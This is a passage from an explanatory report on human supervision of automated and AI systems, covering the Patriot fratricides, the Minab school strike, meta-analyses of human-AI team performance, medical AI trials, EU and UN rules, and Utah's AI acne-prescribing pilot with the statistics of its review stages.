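A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance and published a summary in 2005. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software. This would make sense in a heavy missile attack, when people would be too slow. But in Iraq the Patriots faced nine ballistic-missile attacks, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, there would be about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks,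 so crews should have been quite skeptical of a warning. The task force recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

The second shooting shows how an operator can misunderstand what a machine is about to do. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer responding to a false missile track ordered a unit to ready its launchers. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

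### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the dead at 156, including 120 children, though other reports give different totals. A United Nations fact-finding mission said in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States was responsible, according to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (Geo News, 2026).

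The Pentagon investigated but had not published its findings by 26 November. Egypt Independent reports that investigators submitted them to US Central Command in April, and that an official said the delay was for further examination. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported a plan to withhold the report until after the November elections. The account of the causes below therefore comes from press reports that rely mainly on unnamed officials, some of whom may have reasons to shift the blame.

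American forces were using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines intelligence from many sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the system helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and American databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. For years before the strike, satellite images had shown walls between the school and the compound, separate entrances and a playground. At least some intelligence analysts noticed the changes, but nobody entered them in the main targeting database.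 Officials also blamed short deadlines and heavy reliance on AI.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that the targeting software had repeatedly shown users warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, *Outlook India* reported in September.

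If these accounts are right, a warning about Minab came in time but people did not act on it, whereas the machine's warning in the Tempe crash came too late to help. The accounts are compatible with Palantir's position, since a program that works as intended will still treat a school as a military base if its database lists it as one. They do not show that the strike depended on AI. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody checked, and that AI can speed up this kind of error if it merely copies what the military already does.

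The case for blaming the reliance on AI depends mainly on how much time people had to review the target. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target. An analyst with an hour could have compared the database entry with the satellite images and seen the playground. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders cannot know how long anyone spent on this target, or whether the person who approved it saw those images.

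## What experiments on human-AI teams have found

Finding out how well people and machines usually work together takes experiments, not just failures such as the Minab strike. The experiments must measure the person alone, the machine alone and the two together on the same task. Vaccaro and colleagues searched for such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found 106, which supplied 370 comparisons because many tested several arrangements or used several measures of success. On average, the person and AI together did better than the person alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

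### Putting different experiments on one scale

One experiment counts correct diagnoses, while another has people rate written summaries. To average such results, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each into a unit called Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average:

*g* ≈ (team's average − baseline average) / standard deviation.

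The exact formula includes a small correction for experiments with few participants. The baseline for augmentation is the person alone, and the baseline for synergy is either the person or the AI alone, whichever did better.

Suppose people working alone average 70% correct, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and people with AI average 76.4%. Then *g* is 0.64, and if scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 74% of people without it. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

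The pooled result for augmentation was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). For synergy it was −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07), a small loss.

A hospital can't convert −0.23 into a number of missed cancers, because *g* depends on how much the participants' scores vary. A gain of five points gives a *g* of 1.0 if the scores have a standard deviation of 5, but only 0.25 if the standard deviation is 20. The figure for augmentation may be too high, because less precise experiments tended to report larger gains over the person alone. That pattern, which can arise when journals leave out disappointing results, did not appear for synergy.

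### Who was better alone

The result depended strongly on which partner was better to begin with:

| Better alone | Comparisons | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 249 | 0.74 | −0.54 |
| Human | 121 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| All | 370 | 0.64 | −0.23 |

When the human is better than the AI, augmentation and synergy are the same comparison, so the two figures in that row should match. They differ slightly because the statistical models share information between rows. A separate analysis of those 121 comparisons gives 0.39 for both.

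The bird pictures and hotel reviews described earlier fit this pattern. The AI was equally accurate on both tasks. People were better than the AI on the bird pictures, and the human-AI pair outperformed either alone. On the hotel reviews, people were worse than the AI, and so was the pair. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. That agrees with the theory of error correction, under which a person improves on the AI only by overriding it correctly more often than wrongly.

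The overall figure of −0.23 therefore depends a good deal on which tasks researchers chose. The AI was the better partner in two-thirds of the comparisons. If it had been better in only half, the two synergy figures in the table would average about −0.04. Results also varied widely. In 140 (44%) of the 315 comparisons that measured accuracy in decision tasks, the team was more accurate than either partner alone.

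Teams using narrow systems like the mammogram programs did a little better than the overall average. Synergy averaged −0.02 with deep-learning systems, the kind that reads medical images, compared with −0.59 with simpler statistical models. It averaged 0.07 (−0.22 to 0.36) on tasks with images. These results are compatible with a modest gain or a modest loss. The large breast-screening trials can't show which is right, because they had no group in which the program worked alone.

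Results were also better for open-ended work such as writing (an average of 0.19) than for choosing between fixed options (an average of −0.27). The gain for open-ended work could be due to chance, because it rests on only 34 comparisons, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

### Three experiments that divided the work in advance

In more than 95% of the arrangements, the AI gave its view and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments gave the human and the AI separate subtasks in advance:

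| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing physiotherapy patients | 75% | 87% | 93% |
| Classifying images | 67% | 75% | 84% |
| Summarising posts (score out of 7) | 5.8 | 4.7 | 5.5 |

In the physiotherapy experiment, therapists corrected the AI's analysis of a patient's particular features, and the AI then made the assessment. In the image experiment, the AI handled the pictures on which it was more confident than it expected a person to be, and passed the rest to a person. In the last experiment, the AI drafted a summary and a person edited it.

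The results run against the general pattern. In the first two experiments, the AI was better alone than people were. Teams usually do worse than the AI in such cases, but here they beat it by six and nine points. People were better alone at summaries, where teams usually gain, but the AI's drafts made their work slightly worse. Dividing the work sensibly may therefore matter more than whether people or the AI are better alone. But the average over the three experiments was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the results justify more experiments but don't yet establish this.

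### The 2026 update

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise with AI agents. The agents searched 15,495 records, read the promising papers and extracted the figures. By 26 October 2026, they had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, and they will continue to add new studies.

Augmentation was 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) and synergy was −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). Almost none of the studies had been in the earlier analysis, so this is a real replication. The two analyses' confidence intervals for synergy overlap widely and their tasks differed, so the result is not evidence that synergy has become rarer. Without eight experiments that had unusual results, synergy was −0.20.

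The synergy figure comes from only 171 comparisons in 54 experiments. Most researchers had tested people with and without AI but had not tested the AI alone. Their experiments can show that AI helps people, but not whether people working with AI do better than the AI would by itself.

Teams did better when the human and the AI divided the work, whether compared with the person alone (*p* = 0.005) or with whichever of the two did better alone (*p* = 0.031). This fits the three earlier experiments, but Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory. They tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and the features overlap. Researchers who divide the work may also choose tasks that are easy to divide.

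The automation adds its own risk, since an agent may miss a study or misread a table. The researchers did what they describe as a sanity check on 30 papers at each of three stages. An AI from another company checked 30 more at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions to include a paper, and found no wrong figures in the extracted results. The lack of wrong figures is reassuring, but models from different companies can make the same mistakes.

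The update covers only generative AI, such as language models and image generators, and excludes simple predictive models, so the 2024 analysis remains the more direct evidence on narrow systems. The update is more relevant to general-purpose models, but because peer review takes time, many of the models it covers must be well behind those of late 2026.

### Did people have a chance to learn?

A person can learn when to trust a machine only by finding out when it was right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that participants learned the correct answers as they went along in only 10 of them. In a typical study, people attended one session, had no practice and judged about 30 cases without finding out how they had done.

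On average, synergy was 0.12 with such feedback and −0.17 without it, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. The contrast was sharper in studies where the AI explained its answers:

| AI gave explanations | Comparisons | Synergy (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 24 | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can check them against the correct answers. Someone who sees the AI explain an answer and then learns that the answer was wrong can begin to recognise bad explanations. If people don't learn the correct answers, a plausible explanation only makes the advice more persuasive. This could explain why the 2024 analysis found no benefit from explanations overall.

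The evidence is only correlational. No study in the collection gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. The sample of 24 comparisons is also small. Berger and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call for experiments that vary the feedback. They make a good case that the usual experiment gives people little chance to learn, but a weaker case that learning would produce synergy.

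It is also unclear how much of this would carry over to a hospital. Feedback teaches people well when it is quick and accurate, but a radiologist may wait a year or more to learn of a missed cancer. A hospital could instead have radiologists practise with the program on old mammograms whose outcomes are known.

### Running a shop's stock

In a classroom experiment by Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, a team of human and AI did clearly better than the alternatives. The 69 participants managed the stock of one product at a time. In each period, they decided how much to order, knowing that unsold stock would cost money and an empty shelf would lose sales. A standard ordering algorithm suggested a quantity based on past demand. In some games, a language model also read the algorithm's suggestion and the product description, then made its own recommendation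 with reasons. The table shows the average profit, adjusted so that different games are comparable:

| Who decided | Profit score |
|---|---|
| Algorithm | 0.376 |
| Person, advised by the algorithm | 0.466 |
| Language model, advised by the algorithm | 0.482 |
| The same, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person, advised by both | 0.534 |

People who received both kinds of advice earned about 10% more than the best alternative that did not pair a person with the language model, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

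The records of one game show that some orders never arrived, but the algorithm kept counting them as stock in transit and so ordered too little. The language model did not always detect this, and people helped by ordering more. This is close to a broken-leg case, except that the relevant fact was available to the model. In another game, people helped by cutting their orders for a blazer in summer and raising them towards autumn.

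Everyone in the experiment used the algorithm, so "person alone" here means a person with a narrow system. The experiment therefore shows that adding a language model helps a person who already has the algorithm, and that adding a person helps the algorithm and the model, but it doesn't show how well people do unaided.

An average gain could also arise without any individual beating both alternatives, if weak players copied the model and strong ones ignored it. Each participant played a given game only once, so there is no direct comparison of the same person's results with and without the model. Baek and colleagues therefore calculated the minimum share of people who beat both alternatives. Suppose 70% of people could not reach a certain score either alone or by leaving the game to the model, but only 10% of those working with the model fell short of it. Then at least 60% must have done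 better working with the model than they would have done either way. By this reasoning, the minimum was 30% to 60% of people, depending on the game. Others must have had losses, since the average individual gain was clearly positive in only one of the three games.

Human guidance every four periods was much less useful than a decision in every period, and it produced a slightly lower score than leaving the language model alone. Baek and colleagues warn that better models or better ways of giving guidance could change this. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that occasional human guidance keeps most of the benefit of human judgement.

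A language model can also serve as the broad partner. In 1,320 simulated games without people, the algorithm scored 0.445, one language model 0.494, and that model with the algorithm's advice 0.538. The algorithm did better than the model when demand was steady, because the model treated random variation as a pattern, but worse when demand rose or fell over time. The model was supplying the kind of judgement about context that people supplied in the classroom. A stronger model might also detect the missing orders, which would reduce the human share of the gain.

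### Guessing a hidden word

People and AI systems can also help each other by searching in different places. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) asked groups to find a hidden word such as "compass". Each guess received a score for how close its meaning was to the hidden word, which itself scored about 202. In each of ten rounds, a player made ten guesses and passed the best one to the next player. The groups consisted of people, copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, or both.

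Groups that mixed people with Gemini reached an average best score of 87.8 per round, compared with 65.3 for all-Gemini groups, and all-human groups fell in between. Gemini nearly always guessed words close to the best one so far, even when that word had scored poorly, so its groups got stuck. People were more willing to try something quite different in such cases. In the mixed groups, people did about as well as in all-human groups, while Gemini did much better than in all-Gemini groups.

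Some of this benefit came simply from mixing different players. Groups that combined Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 72.8, about a third of the way from Gemini alone to the human-AI groups. Turning up the randomness in Gemini's answers did not help.

The advantage over people was mainly speed, because the all-human groups had caught up by the last two rounds. The task was also a word game that gave an exact score for every guess, whereas in design or research nobody can say after each attempt how close it came. The experiment also used a small model from 2025. If newer models abandon a bad lead more readily, they will gain less from working with people who do.

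### Being good with AI

The averages in these experiments hide large differences between people. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, asked whether people who are good at a task alone also do it best with AI. They analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o alone 71%, and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B alone 39%.

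After adjusting for question difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. People with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, although it was the stronger partner. They also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they were not just copying its answers. The gap between the two models fell from 32 points when they worked alone to about six when people used them.

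People's skill at answering questions alone and their skill with AI had a correlation of only 0.34, where 1 would mean that both ranked people in the same order. This probably exaggerates how separate the two skills are, because most people had answered only about three questions alone, too few to judge ability well even with a statistical model that allows for the uncertainty. Among those who had answered six alone, the correlation was 0.64, which still leaves more than half of the variation in skill with AI unexplained by skill when working alone.

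The missing skill may be the ability to work out what the AI knows and what it needs to be told. Riedl and Weidmann had language models rate people's messages for signs of this. People with higher ratings did better when working with AI, but not when working alone, and they received better answers from the AI. The cause is uncertain, because a clear message might get a high rating and a good answer whether or not its writer had thought about what the AI knew.

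Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received fixed advice with explanations and could not reply. The advice helped only when the AI was right, and people given wrong advice did worse than those given none. Conversation may therefore give people more chance to find an AI's errors than fixed advice does. But the two experiments also used different people, questions and AI systems, which could explain the contrast.

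If skill at working with AI is partly separate from skill at reading scans, a hospital would have to measure how well each radiologist works with the program, because its best radiologist may not be the best person to supervise it.

### Doctors and patients with chatbots

Medical trials show that people using a capable model can do much worse than the model does alone. In a randomised trial that Ethan Goh and colleagues published in 2024, 50 American doctors diagnosed written cases using their usual reference sources, either with or without GPT-4. Their median scores for diagnostic reasoning were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers wrote, scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who did not use it.

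A later trial by the same group tested 92 doctors on decisions about how to treat and manage patients. This time GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by about 6.5 percentage points, to roughly the level of GPT-4 alone. As was usual in the pooled experiments, the result was augmentation without synergy.

Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some could consult one of three language models, and the others used whatever they would normally use at home. When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, and were no better than people without them at choosing the right kind of care.

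People did not always adopt a correct suggestion from the model, and they often left out details that mattered. In Riedl and Weidmann's data, by contrast, the question contained everything relevant. Patients have to decide which symptoms to mention, which is hard without medical knowledge. Testing the model alone therefore provides little evidence of how well patients will do with it.

These trials used AI models from 2023 and 2024, and the technology has improved a great deal since. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case step by step, asking questions and ordering tests. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that it does this by simulating a panel of clinical experts. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was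 right 83% of the time. General physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and internet searches, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

The comparison is a little unfair to doctors. Park (2026), in the South Korean news site iNews24, relays the objection that specialists or teams of doctors would normally handle cases this hard. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the test was also a simulation and did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft is working with a Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, on a study with real patients. Even so, the lead of 47 points over general physicians is far wider than the 16 points in Goh's trial.

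### When the machine is far ahead

The scores of Microsoft's system and the physicians show what such a lead does to the chance of synergy. Suppose a physician reviews the system's diagnoses, and that the two make their mistakes independently. Out of 100 cases, we would expect:

| | Only the physician is right | Only the AI is right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right 60% of the time (invented) | 24 | 24 | 1 |
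| Emergency cases (47% and 80%) | 9 | 42 | 4.5 |
| Very hard cases (36% and 83%) | 6 | 53 | 8.7 |

On the very hard cases, the AI was wrong in six and right in the other 53. A physician who kept to the right answer in all six would have to override the AI wrongly in fewer than about six of the 53 for the team to beat the AI alone. More generally, the physician would have to be nearly nine times as likely to override the AI when it was wrong as when it was right. Two equally accurate partners need only do better than chance when they disagree. If the same cases are hard for both, the physician would correct fewer than six of the AI's errors and would have to make even fewer wrong overrides.

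A more accurate AI also leaves less room for a person to improve on it. A pair that always chose correctly between the two answers would be right in about 89% of the very hard cases, six percentage points more than the AI alone. If the AI were right 99% of the time, a second opinion could add at most one point. Augmentation, the pair's gain over the person working alone, tends to grow as the AI improves, because a better AI can help the person more. A hospital that compares only doctors with and without AI could therefore see growing benefits even if its doctors using AI were less accurate than the AI alone.

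Synergy is still possible when one partner has a wide lead. The calculation assumes that both partners answer the same question from the same information and that the human then picks an answer. The therapists in the physiotherapy experiment instead corrected part of the AI's input and left the final assessment to it. Similarly, a doctor can improve a system's diagnosis without being better at diagnosis, by examining the patient and reporting a symptom the system couldn't observe. As machines improve, humans will probably have to contribute more by supplying facts and less by second-guessing conclusions.

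A lower average accuracy also doesn't settle whether a person should check the machine, since some errors do far more harm than others. Suppose the physician corrects half of the AI's six correctable errors on the very hard cases but wrongly overrides a fifth of the 53 right answers. The physician would then correct about 3 diagnoses and spoil about 11, and accuracy would fall from 83% to about 75%. The check would still prevent more harm than it caused if the three corrected errors were, on average, more than three and a half times as harmful as the eleven new ones. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about rare, very serious mistakes, and recommend measures of success that account for how serious each kind of error is.

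## Rules for deploying narrow systems under human supervision

Whether human checks on a machine prevent more harm than they cause depends a good deal on how an organisation arranges them. Laws, licences and contracts now fix parts of that arrangement in advance. They must specify at least which cases the system may handle and under what conditions, who may override it, what happens when a case falls outside those limits, and who is accountable for the result.

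Several failures described in earlier sections involved a gap in one of these. The Swiss mammogram program was licensed for use with a machine whose images it read poorly. Uber's test car had an operator on board but did not detect in time that the operator needed to take over.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for hiring, lending and policing, and AI in many products that already need safety approval. Under Article 14, the maker must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition that includes the amendments of July 2026, the supervisors must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

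- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when something is wrong
- stay aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The second item is automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act names. The problem is real, but awareness of it is a weak remedy, since training did not protect the physicians in the Pakistani trial from faulty advice.

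The Act also divides responsibility for supervision awkwardly between the maker and the hospital. The maker has to make awareness possible, but the hospital decides how many images a radiologist must read in an hour, and the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment relied more on the program when they were short of time. Article 26 requires the hospital to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a share of the system's errors that supervisors must catch, so a maker and a hospital could apparently comply with both without measuring whether the supervision works.

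Under Article 14, nobody may act on a match from a system that identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities from this rule.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The delay was partly meant to ensure that companies have technical standards before the duties begin. The National Law Review counts medical devices among the embedded products, so the maker of a mammogram program probably has until August 2028.

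### An eye test and a motorway

Regulators of medical devices and cars were limiting automated systems to stated conditions before the AI Act. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. A clinic can act on its result without an eye specialist seeing the photographs. The authorisation covered adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with the eye disease, and photographs taken with one camera model, the Topcon NW400. It excluded pregnant women, in whom the disease can advance quickly, and people with symptoms such as persistent loss of vision.

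UN Regulation No. 157, which many countries use to approve cars, covers systems that drive in a motorway lane without the driver watching the road. The first version, from 2020, allowed this only at speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour, on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. A later amendment raised the limit to 130 kilometres an hour.

| | Eye-disease program | Motorway system |
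|---|---|---|
| Permitted cases | Certain adults with diabetes, one camera | Certain roads, up to a set speed |
| Who enforces the limits | Mostly the clinic's staff | Mostly the car |
| Outside the limits | Staff send the patient to an eye specialist | The car signals the driver to take over, and stops if nobody responds |
| Who may override | The doctor | The driver, at any time |

The eye-disease program depends on staff to ask whether a patient is pregnant, and American law generally lets doctors use an approved device for purposes its approval does not cover. The car, by contrast, will not switch its system on unless the conditions are met, including a driver seated with the belt fastened.

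A limit that the machine enforces is harder to ignore, but it can cover only conditions that the machine can measure. A car can check its speed and the type of road it is on, but not situations its designers forgot, such as someone crossing the road away from a marked crossing. The regulation deals with this by confining the system to roads where there should be no pedestrians, so that safety depends less on the system's ability to cope with them.

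After the car prompts the driver to take over, it must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds before it begins to stop. Drivers in experiments usually reacted sooner than that, but those in Merat and colleagues' study needed much longer to steer stably again.

The regulation covers approving cars and leaves liability to national law. The British government has been bringing the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 into force in stages. The Act protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives while an authorised system is in control, and makes a company responsible instead.

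### Green's criticism

Ben Green, then a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argued in 2022 that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that requiring supervision that doesn't work makes a faulty or controversial algorithm look acceptable without fixing it, and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. Even so, keeping a "human in the loop" is fast becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026).

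The first ground is too strong as a general claim, although many of the experiments in earlier sections support it. Most of the clinicians' overrides in the bleeding study were wrong, but most overrides in the colitis study were right. People can supervise some systems on some tasks, and their average performance elsewhere is a poor guide to which ones.

A dispute in Utah illustrates the second ground. The state had allowed a company to renew prescriptions with AI, and the medical licensing board called for the program's suspension. The state refused, partly because physicians were still reviewing every renewal, according to News From The States. There had been no serious safety incidents, though outside testers had found weaknesses that someone might exploit deliberately. The physicians' review is a good reason to continue if they catch bad renewals, but if they approve nearly everything,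 it has mainly served to keep the program going.

The worry about blame also has some support. After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The operator had been looking at a phone, so there was some basis for the blame, and Uber settled with members of the victim's family. But only the operator, who had the least control over how the car worked, received a criminal penalty, although investigators had also criticised Uber's supervision of its operators.

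### Testing the person and the machine together

Green's proposal is largely that an organisation should show that its supervision works before relying on it. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its supervisors can do their job. The public would then have a chance to review the justification and the evidence.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) considers oversight effective if it makes harm rarer or less serious, taking into account any risks that the human intervention itself introduces. By this standard, a supervisor's right to press a stop button is not enough to show that oversight is effective.

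*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites a theory that effective supervisors need the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the power to change the outcome but lacked the relevant information. The operator in Tempe had the power and could have seen the woman, but was not watching. Article 14 mostly concerns the first two requirements, since it covers what the machine must provide to its supervisors. Whether supervisors stay attentive depends more on their working conditions, and attention tends to lapse when a machine rarely fails.

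It would be simplest to test the whole arrangement at once. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a way of doing this for AI agents in business. An organisation first chooses a target for reliability, say 95% of cases right. It runs the agent on typical cases and compares policies for deciding which results go to a person. It then picks the policy *π* with

the lowest cost *C*(*π*) for which reliability *R*(*π*) ≥ *Y*,

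where *Y* is the target. Finally, it fixes that policy and tests it on new cases. This last step matters because a policy that looked best on the first cases may have been lucky.

They tried the method on 750 audits of hospital records, with questions such as whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a level of confidence. Two agents were almost equally accurate alone, but needed very different amounts of human review to qualify at a target of 76%:

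| Agent | Right without review | Share needing review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% |

In 10,000 audits, the first agent would need 960 more reviews than the second. Presumably the second agent's confidence better indicated which of its verdicts were wrong. A hospital that compared only the agents' own accuracy would have had no reason to prefer either.

However, the method takes a model of the human reviewer as an input, and Chatrath and colleagues note that simple accept-or-review policies like this one can be compared by replaying saved runs. Such replays can show which cases reach the reviewers but not how well the reviewers handle them. Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 cases right, and the policy sends 30 cases to a clinician, including 15 of the 20 errors. If the clinician always decides correctly, 95 cases end up right. If the clinician corrects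 only 8 of the 15 errors and wrongly changes 2 of the 15 right answers, the total is 86. A hospital would therefore have to test the policy with its own clinicians, working at their normal pace.

The Swedish screening trial tested the radiologists and the program together, so its result applies to that combination of program, threshold, machines and staff. A hospital that changes any of these needs new evidence, so it should keep recording overrides and outcomes after the trial ends.

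### Acne prescriptions in Utah

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health, a New York-based company, began a one-year pilot in Utah in which AI prescribes acne treatments. Patients answer questions and photograph their faces, and the AI produces a treatment plan and, where appropriate, a prescription. Utah normally requires a licence to practise medicine, but it can relax a rule for one company for a limited time to gather evidence on whether the rule should change.

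According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI may prescribe only certain topical treatments, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. Automatic rules block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. When a case falls outside the limits, the AI must stop and pass it to a person, and the state writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by passing on fewer cases. This condition is sensible because a company that saves money on every case it keeps has a reason to count fewer cases as outside the limits.

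Supervision becomes lighter in three stages, which ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes:

| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| First, at least four weeks | The first 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before it reaches the patient |
| Second, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
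| Third | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a person |

To move up a stage, the company must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians and no serious adverse events, and obtain the state's written approval. A severe adverse event must be reported to the regulators within 24 hours and puts every prescription back under human review. This return to review is important because it lets supervision become stricter as well as lighter.

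The pilot also assigns responsibility for mistakes, at least formally. Every prescription goes out under a human physician's licence. The state's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service and requires it to carry insurance or cover the risk itself. Green's worry about blame still partly applies in the third stage, when no physician will have read most of the prescriptions that carry a physician's name, but an injured patient can also bring a claim against the company.

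Meeting the 95% agreement target would not by itself show that the AI prescribes well. The physicians in the first stage review a prescription that the AI has already written, so they may agree because they defer to it. A physician who approved everything would agree 100% of the time. The earlier renewal pilot has the same problem. According to a presentation by the State of Utah, clinicians there agreed with the AI as often as with one another, which is encouraging if they formed their opinions independently. Nolla could test for deference by having one of the two physicians choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice. It could also plant some wrong prescriptions among the real ones and count how many the physicians reject.

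### What 100 or 500 reviews can reveal

Even perfect reviewers can't find an error that doesn't occur in the cases they review. Suppose the AI makes a certain dangerous error once in every 1,000 prescriptions. If *p* is the error rate and *n* the number of cases, the chance that the reviewed cases include at least one such error is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

For 100 cases this is 1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 9.5%. The right-hand column of the table gives the highest error rate that a clean record would leave plausible, meaning that at any higher rate the chance of seeing no errors would be below 5%:

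| Cases reviewed | Chance of at least one 1-in-1,000 error | Highest plausible error rate after no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 3% |
| 500 | 39% | 0.6% |
| 600 | 45% | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.1% |

The first stage would therefore miss the error about nine times in ten. By the 500th case, the chance of having seen it is still only 39%. If the reviewers overlook 30% of the errors in front of them, that chance falls to about 30%. The table includes a row for 600 cases because KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the second stage covers the next 500 or so patients, which would make about 600 in all, but the difference hardly matters.

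The agreement target would not help either, because an AI that made only this error would still agree with careful physicians 99.9% of the time.

The third stage is slower still. If Nolla issued 1,000 prescriptions a month, physicians would review a sample of 100 and would need about two and a half years to have a 95% chance of coming across the error. By then it would have affected about 30 patients. Some of these cases would come to light sooner because physicians review every reported side effect and the company says it refers patients who are not improving to a clinician. An error that caused no obvious symptoms could go unnoticed.

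The early reviews are a good test for common faults. An error that affected one prescription in 20 would almost certainly turn up among the first 100. But the reviews can't rule out rare errors, which require other safeguards. A regulator who treated a clean record of 500 cases as proof of safety would be making a serious mistake.

Safety depends partly on the choice of task. A cream that fails to clear someone's acne does little harm, and the patient can stop using it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it is more reluctant to allow a test when a mistake could do serious or lasting damage. The same 500 reviews would be far too few for a drug that could kill one patient in 1,000.

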